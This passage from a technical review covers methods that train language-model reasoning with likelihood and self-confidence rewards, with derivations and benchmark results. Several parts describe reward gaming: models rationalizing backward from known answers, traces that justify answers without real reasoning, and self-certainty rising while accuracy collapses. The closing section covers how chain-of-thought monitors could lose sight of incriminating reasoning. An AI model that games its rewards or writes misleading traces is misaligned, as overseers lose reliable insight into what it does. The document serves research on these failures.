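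By Bayes' rule, the fraction in the second line equals p(z ∣ x, y), the probability that the model wrote trace z given that it reached answer y. This is the posterior, and p(z ∣ x), the probability of the trace before we know the answer, is the prior. The gradient is therefore an average over the posterior. For each trace, one term raises the probability of the trace, and the other raises the probability of the answer given that trace.

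Dividing the posterior by the prior leaves p(y ∣ x, z) / p(y ∣ x). Knowing the answer therefore raises a trace's probability if the trace makes the answer more likely than the model's traces do on average, and this is the framework's only criterion for a good trace.

Suppose a model can write only three traces for some question:

| | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of the trace | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
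| Probability of the answer after the trace | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Product of the two | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Posterior probability of the trace | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The products add up to 0.30, which is the marginal likelihood, and dividing each product by 0.30 gives the posterior. Trace A is the model's usual approach, but it rarely leads to the answer, so its probability falls from 0.6 to 0.2. Trace C leads to the answer most reliably, but trace B has the highest posterior probability because the model writes it three times as often as C.

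If this posterior became the model's new prior, its chance of reaching the answer would rise from 0.30 to 0.54. Alternating between finding the posterior and training the model towards it is a standard algorithm called expectation-maximization.

### Jensen's inequality

Sampling from the posterior is difficult because a language model writes from left to right. It can easily produce traces from the question alone, but it has no direct way to produce them in proportion to how well they fit an answer that comes later.

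A simpler objective samples traces from the prior and averages the log-probability of the answer after each one. In the example, this average is 0.6 · log 0.1 + 0.3 · log 0.5 + 0.1 · log 0.9 = −1.60, while the log marginal is log 0.30 = −1.20. The average is lower because the logarithm curves downward, so a very small probability lowers the average of the logs more than a large one raises it. By Jensen's inequality, an average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average, so increasing the simpler objective raises a lower bound on the log marginal.

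*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* notes that the gap, 0.40 in this example, equals the KL divergence between the prior and the posterior. The gap is zero if every trace makes the answer equally likely. Trace A alone contributes −1.38 of the simpler objective's −1.60, so that objective depends mostly on how badly the model's worst common approach performs.

Drawing several traces narrows the gap. The multi-sample bound averages the answer's probability over n traces before taking the logarithm, so one good trace can make up for a bad one. For the three traces above, the bound is −1.60 with one sample, −1.43 with two and −1.32 with four, and it approaches −1.20 as n grows.

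### From filtering traces to sampling them

The earliest of these methods checks answers instead of computing their probabilities. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) prompted GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with a few worked examples and had it write a trace and an answer for each training question. They kept the traces that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model. The gradient from fine-tuning on these traces approximates that of reinforcement learning with a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

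With filtering alone, the model learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong. For those, Zelikman and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, asked for a trace leading to it, and trained the model as if it had written the trace without the hint. They call this rationalization. In effect, it draws traces from a distribution that depends on the answer, as the posterior does.

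GPT-J fine-tuned to answer directly scored 60.0% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. STaR reached 68.8% without rationalization and 72.5% with it, close to the 73.0% scored by GPT-3, a model 30 times as large, when it was fine-tuned to answer directly. On grade-school word problems, rationalization raised the score only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) set out to sample the posterior properly. Their method, TRICE, stores one trace for each question. At each step, the model writes a new trace from the question alone. The new trace replaces the stored one only if it gives the correct answer. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of techniques that sample from a distribution through a series of random updates. The stored traces come to resemble draws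 from the posterior, provided the model does not change too fast.

TRICE also scores traces only as right or wrong. Its gradient raises the probability of the stored correct traces, and a refinement that reduces noise also lowers the probability of new traces that fail. Phan and colleagues applied it to a version of Google's PaLM 2, training only a set of numerical vectors placed before the prompt. On GSM8K, TRICE scored 74.7% and STaR scored 53.5%. By the end of training, TRICE had found a correct trace for about 99% of the training questions, compared with 80% for STaR.

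Much of that advantage may come from using fresh traces rather than from the Markov chain. A simpler baseline drew several new traces per question and trained on the correct ones. It beat TRICE on GSM8K, scoring 77.9%. But it averaged only 64.6% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 varied reasoning tasks, compared with 72.8% for TRICE.

*Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) trains a model to sample traces directly from the posterior. The reward is the joint probability that a language model gives to the question, trace and answer, which is proportional to the posterior when the question and answer are fixed. Ordinary reinforcement learning with this reward would eventually settle on the highest-scoring trace, which is B in the three-trace example. The paper instead uses a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to produce each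 trace with a probability proportional to its reward. In the example, it would keep producing all three traces, in the proportions 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

The gradient comes from a balancing loss. For any two points where a trace could end, the loss compares the ratio of the model's probabilities of stopping at each point with the ratio of the rewards for stopping there. The loss is zero when the two ratios match. Because they should match for any text, the model can also learn from stored traces that it would no longer write.

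Hu and colleagues showed the difference by asking a model for random whole numbers up to 100. PPO, which maximizes reward, taught the model to give valid numbers but didn't remove its strong preference for some of them. After GFlowNet training, the KL divergence from a uniform distribution fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001. GFlowNet training also helped with reasoning when data were scarce, beating supervised fine-tuning by 10.9 percentage points at judging whether a sentence was subjective with only ten labelled examples.

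### Scoring the reference answer directly

In the methods that followed in 2025, the model writes traces from the question alone, and the probability of the reference answer serves as a graded reward. These methods fit into the reinforcement learning software that developers already use.

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* proposes JEPO, which draws traces from the policy and optimizes the Jensen bound. A full hidden-variable treatment would train a second model that sees the answer and proposes traces for it. In the one-sample version of JEPO, the reward for a trace z is log p(y ∣ x, z), the log-probability of the answer y given the question x and the trace. In the multi-sample version, each trace gets credit for how much including it changes the log of the group's average probability for the answer. If trace A gives the answer probability 0.1 and trace B gives it 0.5, the average is 0.3, so A's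 credit is log 0.3 − log 0.5 = −0.51 and B's is log 0.3 − log 0.1 = +1.10. On held-out MATH problems, JEPO with four samples performed about as well as reinforcement learning with a symbolic answer checker, although the checker led to higher scores on the training questions.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) leave out the logarithm in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*. Their method, VeriFree, rewards a trace with p(y ∣ x, z). If only one string counts as correct, this equals the average reward an exact-match check would give to answers sampled after that trace. After trace B, for example, the check would return 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, while VeriFree always returns 0.5. VeriFree's gradient estimate therefore has the same expected value but less noise. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects, VeriFree raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 33.3% to 46.9%,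 compared with 47.0% for training with a separate verifier model.

The equivalence fails when an answer can take several forms, such as 8/5 and 1.6. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward signals, concludes that VeriFree avoids the false positives of verifier models but has the false negatives of exact matching. Adding equivalent answers to the training data helped only slightly.

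*RLPR* subtracts the score the answer gets without a trace, then limits the resulting reward to between 0 and 1. A trace that makes the answer less likely therefore scores zero, no matter how much less likely. The reward multiplies an ordinary policy gradient for the response the model wrote, including its own answer.

The three methods also differ in whether they train the model to produce the reference answer, which corresponds to the last term of the gradient derived above:

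| Method | Reward for a trace | Direct training on the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| JEPO, one sample | Log-probability of the answer | Yes, with full weight after every trace |
| JEPO, several samples | Log of the average probability across the group | Yes, weighted by each trace's share of the group's total |
| VeriFree | Probability of the answer | Yes, weighted by that probability |
| RLPR | Average token probability, minus the average without a trace | No |

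Zhou and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that giving every trace full weight could teach a model to ignore its own reasoning. Suppose a trace concludes that 7 apples remain when the correct answer is 6. The one-sample objective still trains the model to write 6 after that trace. VeriFree gives the trace little weight, because 6 is improbable after it. The multi-sample form of JEPO partly avoids the problem, since a flawed trace gets little weight next to a good one. But the weights within a group always add up to 1, so if every trace in the group is flawed, JEPO still trains the model at full weight towards an answer that none of them supports.

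Reinforcement pre-training extends the approach from question-and-answer data to ordinary text. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong et al., 2025) trains a 14-billion-parameter model to reason before predicting the next token of mathematical documents. It uses GRPO with a verifiable reward, which is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the beginning of the real continuation, up to the end of a token, and 0 otherwise.

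Before training, the model predicted the hardest tokens correctly 20.4% of the time when it answered directly, but only 1.4% of the time when it reasoned first. Training raised its accuracy with reasoning to 23.8%, and its MMLU-Pro score rose from 68.9% to 71.1%. *RLP* (2025) also rewards reasoning before prediction during pretraining, but it uses a graded score that needs no verifier and works on any text, including web pages.

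### Probability or log-probability

Taking the logarithm changes how much a model learns from each question. The gradient of p(y ∣ x) equals p(y ∣ x) times the gradient of log p(y ∣ x). With plain probability, a question the model answers correctly one time in a thousand has a thousandth of the weight it would have with log-probability. Phan and colleagues say this weighting can make a model "give up" on questions it cannot yet solve, and they attribute STaR's neglect of hard questions to it.

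On long answers, plain probability gives almost no signal. Suppose a reference proof has 200 tokens, and each token has a probability of 0.80 after a poor trace and 0.85 after a better one. The probability of the whole proof rises from about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ to 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, a difference far too small to train on. The log-probability, by contrast, rises from −44.6 to −32.5. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, would magnify the difference in plain probability, but the best trace in a group would then usually receive nearly all the credit. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* found that models learned almost nothing from long proofs when rewarded with plain probability. They did learn with log-probability, though their traces shrank to a few tokens.

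A log-probability reward punishes confident errors much more heavily than a plain probability reward does. If a trace lowers the right answer's probability from 1% to 0.01%, the plain reward falls by less than 0.01. The log reward falls by 4.6, as much as it would gain if the probability rose from 1% to 100%. This discourages the model from ruling out the right answer, but one very bad trace can dominate a group. JEPO limits each trace's normalized credit to between −1 and +1, and *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* describes normalization as especially important for this reward because its values vary so widely.

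*RLPR* averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens instead of multiplying them, which makes the reward less sensitive to a single unlikely token. For example, token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 have a product of 0.0063 and an average of 0.54. Raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times as large but raises the average only to 0.55. Replacing the average with the product, which is the likelihood of the whole answer, lowered accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems that require theorems, from 55.4% to 33.5%.

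But an average token probability is no longer the probability of the answer. In the example, the reward is above 0.5 although the model would almost never write the first token. If that token decides the answer, as the sign of a number can, a trace that points to the wrong answer still gets a fairly high reward. The reference text also raises the probabilities of the later tokens, because the model predicts them with the beginning of the correct answer already in its context.

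### Whether a known answer grounds the trace

The strongest argument for likelihood rewards is that the target comes from outside the model, so a trace cannot score well just by being easy to predict. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, an extra solved problem at the end of a response inflated self-certainty. Under a likelihood reward, it would help only if it made the reference answer more likely. *RLPR* offers some evidence for this argument. Among responses to the same question, its reward had almost no correlation with length or entropy (average coefficients of −0.06 and 0.06). These responses came from a model that had not been trained on the reward, so they do not show what a model would learn to exploit.

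The reward also agreed well with human annotators. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, on general questions, the reward separated correct from incorrect responses with a score of about 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rule-based checker scored 0.61 and a trained verifier model 0.69. But the annotators judged whether each response was correct, so the comparison supports the reward as a measure of answers more than of reasoning.

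The mathematics has the same limit, since the three-trace example doesn't specify why trace C makes the answer likely. Trace C might be a careful derivation, or it might be a lucky guess stated in the opening line, followed by an argument that fits it. If the probabilities are the same, so are the posterior and the gradient. A trace can raise the likelihood of an answer by hinting at it or justifying it, without containing the reasoning that would have found it. Subtracting the score without a trace, as *RLPR* does, does not remove this possibility. If the answer's average token probability is 0.3 without a trace and 0.99 after a trace that simply states it, that trace receives a reward of 0.69.

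A model can most easily give a correct answer without sound reasoning when it sees the answer before writing the trace, as in STaR's rationalization step. Zelikman and colleagues published examples of correct answers with poor reasoning. In one, the model argues that a small dog would bark up a tree because "Squirrels are not small dogs." In another, a model that had seen hints during training writes that people wait for flights at an airport, then concludes that the answer is a train station. The hinted answer was always the final answer in that training data, and the model seems to have learned to repeat it regardless of the reasoning in the trace.

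Twenty crowdworkers also ranked explanations for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after STaR training. They were 30% more likely to rank the STaR explanation above the earlier one. This suggests the explanations became more convincing. But the workers judged how well each explanation justified an answer they already knew to be correct, and a good rationalization would pass that test as easily as a real derivation.

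Hiding the answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. A model that guesses on five-way multiple-choice questions is right one time in five on average, and filtering by answer keeps the reasoning traces behind those lucky guesses. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied traces, they got more correct answers from incorrect reasoning. In arithmetic, the written working gradually became meaningless and the model stopped improving. Phan and colleagues also saw correct answers with incorrect reasoning, but their model still improved on most tasks, perhaps because it was stronger to begin with.

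The most direct test comes from reweighted wake-sleep, a method that Phan and colleagues tried and rejected. It trains a second model, the guide, which sees the correct answer and proposes traces for it. If knowing the answer helped the guide find better reasoning, its traces should have differed from the ordinary model's well before the end. In some runs, the traces shrank to nothing. With careful tuning they survived, but the guide copied the ordinary model's reasoning and then gave the correct answer, even when the reasoning led to a different one. In one run, the KL divergence between the two models was only about 0.61 nats over the reasoning but about 42.5 nats over the final answer, so almost all the effect of knowing the answer appeared in the last line.

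A reader could at least notice that kind of failure, because the answer does not follow from the text above it. But Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry solution that a model built backward from a hint, and it looked like ordinary working. The result also does not carry over directly to JEPO, VeriFree or RLPR, where the model writes the trace without seeing the answer. There, the model can reveal the answer in the trace only if it has already guessed or memorized it.

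Dong and colleagues report a related shortcut in Quiet-STaR, a 2024 method that rewards a model for writing thoughts that help it predict the text that follows. They say models tend to exploit this reward by repeating the target token in the thought, though they give no measurements. Dong and colleagues' own all-or-nothing reward removes the extra credit for making an already correct prediction more certain, but it still gives full credit to a thought that names the right token at once without giving a reason.

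## The case that confidence rewards only sharpen what the model already believes

A confidence reward is computed only from the model's own probabilities, so it adds no new information about the question, unlike a likelihood reward, which uses a correct answer from outside the model. Critics conclude that training on confidence can only strengthen preferences the model already has, which should help when the answer it favours is right and do harm when that answer is wrong. On this view, the early gains from methods such as Intuitor would come from questions where the model already favoured the right answer, and further training would add little except false confidence.

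### Raising probabilities to a power

The simplest case needs only a short derivation. Suppose a question has a few possible answers, and a fixed reference model gives answer y the probability q(y). The reward for y is log q(y), and a KL penalty with coefficient b keeps the policy p close to the reference model. Training looks for the p that maximises

Σ p(y) log q(y) − b · Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

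while the probabilities p(y) add up to 1. At the best p, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. The derivative with respect to p(y) must therefore equal the same constant c for every answer:

log q(y) − b · [log (p(y) / q(y)) + 1] = c

Solving for p(y) gives

p(y) ∝ q(y)^(1 + 1/b)

Training raises each reference probability to a power greater than 1 and rescales the results to add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that only this distribution maximizes the training objective. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that, for any other fixed reward r, the same derivation gives p(y) ∝ q(y) · exp(r(y)/b), where q(y) is the reference probability.

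Take three answers with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After training, b = 1 (power 2) | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| After training, b = 0.5 (power 3) | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

The stronger training raises accuracy from 50% to 78% if the first answer is correct, but lowers it from 30% to 17% if the second is correct. The ranking of the answers never changes, and as b approaches zero, the first answer's probability approaches 100%.

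In a language model, the formula applies to whole responses, and many responses can end in the same answer. Suppose one response with probability 0.3 gives answer X, and seven responses with probability 0.1 each give answer Y. The model answers Y 70% of the time. Squaring the probabilities gives X a weight of 0.09 and Y a total of 0.07, so X becomes the more common answer, at 56%. A reward for probable responses can therefore change the model's most common answer. Majority voting avoids this because it counts all the responses that give each answer.

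### When the scorer changes with the policy

Intuitor and most similar methods score responses with the current policy, not with a fixed model. In the derivation, this replaces the reward log q(y) with log p(y). A response that becomes more probable then also earns a higher reward at the next update. Collecting terms, the objective becomes

(1 − b) · Σ p(y) log p(y) + b · Σ p(y) log q(y)

If b is greater than 1, the best policy is proportional to q(y) raised to the power b/(b − 1), which is sharper than the best policy under a fixed scorer. With b = 2, for example, the first answer's probability is 0.66 instead of 0.58. If b is 1 or less, the best policy gives all the probability to the most probable answer. With b = 0.5, the second answer therefore has a probability of zero, compared with 0.17 under a fixed scorer. These thresholds do not apply directly to GRPO, which rescales the rewards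 within each group.

A fixed scorer therefore gives sharpening a definite stopping point. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) uses this by choosing the power in advance and training a policy towards the resulting distribution. But Zhao and colleagues found that the policy can learn to game a fixed scorer.

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) shows that ordinary training on exact samples from a model's own distribution leaves that distribution unchanged on average. In practice, software usually discards the least likely tokens before sampling, and training may fit each sampled answer more than once. With both of these changes, the model's entropy fell by 60% over four rounds. A confidence reward would sharpen the model even without them, because it favours some samples over others.

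### Why sharpening can help

According to *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024), training can improve accuracy without adding information because it saves computation. A model can easily compute the probability of a finished response, but finding the most probable of all possible responses is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method does it efficiently for every model. The best response may therefore be implicit in the model's probabilities even though the model rarely writes it.

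Greedy decoding, which chooses the most probable token at each step, can miss the most probable complete response. Suppose a response can begin with A, at probability 0.6, or B, at 0.4. After A, two continuations are equally likely, so each complete response has a probability of 0.30. After B, one continuation has a probability of 0.9, so that complete response has a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding starts with A and misses it. Training can raise that response's probability, and once it exceeds one half, greedy decoding always finds it.

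Training can only reinforce responses that the model samples, so the theory includes a coverage condition. The coverage coefficient is the average, over questions, of 1 divided by the base model's probability of its most probable response. It is 2 if that probability is always 0.5, and 50 if it is always 0.02. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to this coefficient for any method that only samples responses and computes their probabilities.

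The condition is hard to meet for long traces. If the most probable response has 200 tokens, each with probability 0.95, its total probability is about 0.000035, and the coefficient is about 28,500. A looser version of the theory, which allows responses that are nearly the most probable, needs much less coverage. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unfamiliar responses can also avoid depending on coverage, but only under further assumptions, including that the best response is more probable than every other by a fixed margin, since two almost equally probable responses earn almost the same reward.

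Coverage concerns the model's most probable response, whether or not it is correct, so a model could satisfy the condition perfectly and learn to be wrong every time. Huang and colleagues tested whether probable responses are also good ones by drawing 50 responses to each question and keeping the most probable. This beat a single random response for every model and task they tried, but it did not always beat greedy decoding, and in some cases accuracy fell as they drew more responses. One reason was that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's probabilities were a poor guide to correctness. Another was that short responses tend to have higher total probabilities, so with GPT-3.5, the method chose answers that left out useful reasoning.

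They then fine-tuned two models on the most probable responses. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy improved over greedy decoding by a relative 19% on MATH, 12% on a set of logic puzzles and 2% on GSM8K. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they do not show whether the gains would have lasted.

Reinforcement learning may add problems of its own. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) found that sharpening a model's outputs at inference time could compete with reinforcement learning on a task reward, but that using reinforcement learning to sharpen the model was highly unstable.

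### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues give the fullest version of the critics' case, and their theory starts with majority voting. Let m be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer. A reward of 1 for that answer and 0 for any other multiplies the weight of every response that gives it by e^(1/b). If each update reached its optimum, the new probability would be

m · e^(1/b) / (m · e^(1/b) + 1 − m)

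With b = 1, a majority answer that starts at 0.50 would rise to 0.73, then 0.88, then 0.95. Real updates move only part of the way to these values. By the theorem, m still converges to 1, provided that the majority answer never changes and every update makes real progress. Responses that lead to the majority answer keep their original proportions, so in theory the policy settles on one answer while still reaching it through different traces.

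He and colleagues checked this on four MATH500 problems, training on each one separately and sampling 1,024 responses per update. The majority answer started with 7% to 15% of the responses and had at least 98.5% on every problem after 50 updates.

He and colleagues also argue that the other confidence rewards work by the same mechanism. Each reward compares the model's distribution with a second distribution, called the anchor. Self-certainty rewards distance from a uniform anchor, while the other rewards favor closeness to a concentrated one. But they prove convergence only for majority voting. They sketch a proof for rewards with a concentrated anchor and say that self-certainty needs separate analysis, because a more probable response does not always have higher self-certainty.

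The main experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three competitions. At first, training with majority-vote rewards matched or beat training with answer keys. Later, the reward kept rising because the model's answers agreed with each other more often, but its accuracy fell.

He and colleagues compared five confidence rewards on this model, and each failed differently. Rewarding the product of the token probabilities made responses very short. The average entropy and mean log-probability rewards led to repetitive text, because repeated tokens are easy to predict. With majority voting and self-certainty, performance declined more slowly and did not collapse during one pass through the data.

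Training settings strongly affected how soon the model collapsed. With majority voting, splitting each batch into single-question updates caused collapse within 20 steps, because later updates used rewards that no longer matched the policy. Sampling 32 responses per question led to collapse within 180 steps, and 16 responses within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass through the data. A KL penalty of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. When He and colleagues combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes.

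They conclude that collapse is a basic limit, not an engineering problem. The evidence is strong for majority voting on their main model but weaker for self-certainty. Changing the number of responses barely affected the self-certainty runs, which neither collapsed nor improved much, and adding a KL penalty prevented collapse in the period they tested.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a separate test on Qwen and Llama models in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Majority voting helped only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model with extra mathematical training, while Qwen2.5-3B improved for a time on science questions but collapsed after 500 steps.

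Their experiment with wrong answer keys helps explain why. They replaced the correct answers to some training questions with the model's most frequent wrong answers. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science when 70% of the labels were wrong, which suggests that reinforcing a model's common mistakes is not enough to cause collapse. One difference is that these wrong labels were fixed, whereas a majority label changes with the policy. The policy can therefore earn the full majority-vote reward by giving the same output every time, which is what Rahman and colleagues saw.

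Wrong labels contribute to the problem. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that replacing wrong majority labels with correct answers on a well-chosen set of questions substantially reduced collapse.

### Effects on other questions

The sharpening formula treats each question separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. Training on one question can change the answers to others, which makes the results harder to predict.

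He and colleagues first trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH500 problems, one at a time, with mean log-probability as the reward. For 22 of the problems, the model's greedy answer stayed right or wrong, and the model became more confident in it. Of the other three, two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. This is close to what the sharpening view predicts.

They then trained the model separately on six problems where its most confident response was usually wrong. Two problems outside the training set still went from wrong to right, but they were the same two that had become correct when the model trained on them directly. The model could already reach their correct answers easily, so the result may not extend to typical problems.

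A larger test used 32 training problems, chosen because the majority answer was almost always wrong. Training with majority voting made the model more certain of those wrong answers, yet its scores on two competitions improved. Over 600 updates, training on 32 or 128 randomly chosen problems caused no collapse, while training on 512 or more consistently did. With 32 problems, the model also stayed closer to the original, at about half the KL divergence reached with 512. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model's answers to those problems without changing its general behaviour. Confidence rewards are therefore more promising for adapting a model to a small, specific task than for general training.

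The strongest evidence against a simple sharpening account comes from an appendix to the same study. If majority voting only made a model consistent, the trained model's accuracy should approach that of the original model's majority vote and stop there. He and colleagues trained two models on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, without the answers, and tested them on the same problems:

| Model | Original model, majority of 1,024 responses | After training, average single response |
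|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 68.1% |

Both models went well past the supposed limit, so training must have changed some majority answers from wrong to right. Reinforcing answers to some problems probably helped with others. The problems were public before the Qwen2.5 models came out, so memorization may also have contributed. Either way, a reward that adds no information can still help a model combine what it has already learned in new ways, and its original majority answers do not set a firm limit.

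### The collapse step as a measure of the starting model

If training on confidence works only while confidence and correctness agree, the time until collapse might indicate how well they agreed at the start. He and colleagues define the collapse step as the first step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of responses for which the majority-vote reward matches the reward from an answer key. It approaches zero when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

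Among seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that took longer to collapse under confidence rewards also gained more on the 2024 AIME when trained with answer keys instead. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Measuring this took less than a fifth of the tokens needed to train them all with answer keys. A developer could use such a test to choose a model before paying for a full run.

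He and colleagues say the measure needs no correct answers. Training doesn't need them, but detecting the collapse does, because reward accuracy is calculated by comparing the rewards with an answer key. Some smaller models also did better on the measure than larger ones. Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable for much longer than the 4-billion-parameter version, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama variant stayed stable for longer than its 8-billion-parameter counterpart. Larger models are usually better at mathematics, so an early collapse may partly reflect how fast a model changes during training, not only how good it was to begin with.

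Rahman and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the starting model matters by changing it. Llama-3.2-3B improved little or not at all under majority voting. It did improve when it was first fine-tuned on detailed reasoning traces, and it improved more when that fine-tuning followed training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions did not help. The better starting models also wrote traces that more often logically supported their answers. Rahman and colleagues call this faithfulness, but a trace can support an answer without reflecting the computation that produced it.

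### Self-certainty rising while accuracy falls to zero

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme failures, which occurred when Intuitor was rerun on three models. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on held-out MATH problems fell from 73.43% at step 30 to zero at step 80. Over the same steps, its average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 and its entropy fell by about 70%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy also fell to zero while its self-certainty rose.

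Other Intuitor runs in the same paper did much better. In one comparison, accuracy peaked at 69.7% and ended at 62.7%. Lu and colleagues used three times the learning rate of He and colleagues, which may explain why self-certainty failed much sooner in some of Lu and colleagues' runs. Zhao and colleagues also saw it fail at higher learning rates.

In one Intuitor example, the problem is to add up the divisors of 284 that are smaller than 284 (1, 2, 4, 71 and 142), then do the same with the total. Partway through training, the model found all five divisors and gave the correct answer. At the end of training, it calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142 but left 142 out of its list, checked the list several times without correcting it, and answered incorrectly. The later response was longer and had higher self-certainty (101.60, compared with 93.74). A careful reader could still find the error,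 since 142 appears in the trace, but the repeated checking would be a misleading sign of reliability.

Lu and colleagues also construct a small mathematical example in which accuracy must rise and then fall. A model writes two tokens, and the first decides whether the response is correct. After the common wrong choice, the model's prediction for the second token is completely uncertain. After the correct choice it is more concentrated, and after a rare wrong choice it is more concentrated still. Self-certainty therefore favours the correct choice over the common mistake, but favours the rare mistake most of all:

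| Stage of training | Common wrong choice | Correct choice | Rare wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Highest accuracy | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Later | below 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.88 |

Probability first moves from the common mistake to the correct choice, so accuracy rises. Probability then moves to the rare mistake, and accuracy falls towards zero while self-certainty keeps increasing. The example leaves out the KL penalty and keeps the second token's probabilities fixed, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

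The sharpening view doesn't fully explain why the model ends up making a choice that it originally made only 1% of the time. Self-certainty rewards text that leads to confident predictions, even if the model was unlikely to write that text at first. The reward adds no outside information, but it can do more than strengthen the choices the model already favoured. A calibration reward would penalise confident errors, but it would need correct answers to identify them.

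### Selective rewards

Lu and colleagues believe that much of the problem comes from averaging. A response can have a high average self-certainty because a few parts are extremely predictable, even if the model is unsure elsewhere. Their method, Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), requires a response to be more confident than its competitors across most of its length.

SIF sorts the tokens in each response from most to least certain and averages their certainty within each of ten 100-token windows, spread evenly along the sorted list. It then compares responses to the same question in pairs, and a response wins if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten windows. A response gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of the others, and 0 otherwise. SIF leaves responses shorter than 550 tokens out of training, and skips a question if all the remaining responses have the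 same reward.

The table shows average accuracy, in percent, over 12 mathematics and science benchmarks. The SIF scores come from the end of training, while the Intuitor and answer-key scores come from each run's best checkpoint.

| Model | Before | Intuitor | SIF | Answer keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.02 | 34.48 | 39.19 | 36.09 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.18 | 43.46 | 45.29 | 43.81 |
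| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.68 | 24.91 | 26.17 | 27.55 |

On both Qwen models, SIF beat training with answer keys, which is a serious objection to the claim that confidence rewards are bound to be inferior. Simpler changes did not work nearly as well. Giving a reward of 1 to the two most self-certain responses in each group raised Qwen3-1.7B's peak accuracy on MATH to 75.89%, but its final accuracy was 6.14%. Randomly discarding 40% of the responses led to a final accuracy of 15.14%. In a separate comparison, excluding short responses slowed the decline, but accuracy ended at 65.2%, compared with 72.7% for SIF.

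The reply has limits. Training lasted only 115 steps, while He and colleagues' most stable run avoided collapse for about 1,000. SIF's accuracy on its own training problems fell from 75.20% midway through training to 71.09% at the end, so a later collapse remains possible. The selection is also only slightly better than chance at finding correct responses. At the end of training, 73.27% of the responses it kept were correct, compared with 71.09% of all responses. Qwen2.5-Math models can also improve with random rewards, so the large gain there is weaker evidence than it appears.

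SIF raised Llama's average by only 1.49 points, compared with 15.17 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Answer keys added only 2.87 points on Llama, so SIF achieved about half that gain. Majority voting did better on Llama, reaching 27.07%. Llama's answers apparently contained a usable signal that its self-certainty mostly failed to capture, which suggests that the choice of confidence measure matters as well as the strength of the starting model.

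## The case that rewarding the chain of thought endangers monitoring

A confidence reward could improve a model's answers but leave its developers worse off if it also made the chain of thought a less reliable guide to what the model is about to do. Korbak and colleagues, about forty researchers at AI companies, government institutes and universities, argue more generally that chains of thought are useful for oversight partly because of how developers currently train models, and that a change in training could end this.

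### Why a monitor can read a trace

Monitoring works best when the model has to write its reasoning down and people can understand what it writes. Hard tasks require written reasoning because the model uses its chain of thought as working memory. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning anyway, which lets a monitor catch some misbehaviour, but nothing forces them to keep doing so.

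The architecture does not guarantee that people can understand the text, because a model could in principle give its tokens meanings that nobody else can decode. Korbak and colleagues think this is unlikely by default, because training on human text leaves models with a strong "natural language prior", a tendency to use words in a trace much as people do. Even if people can read the trace, a hard task ensures only that some of the reasoning appears in it, and the incriminating part may be missing.

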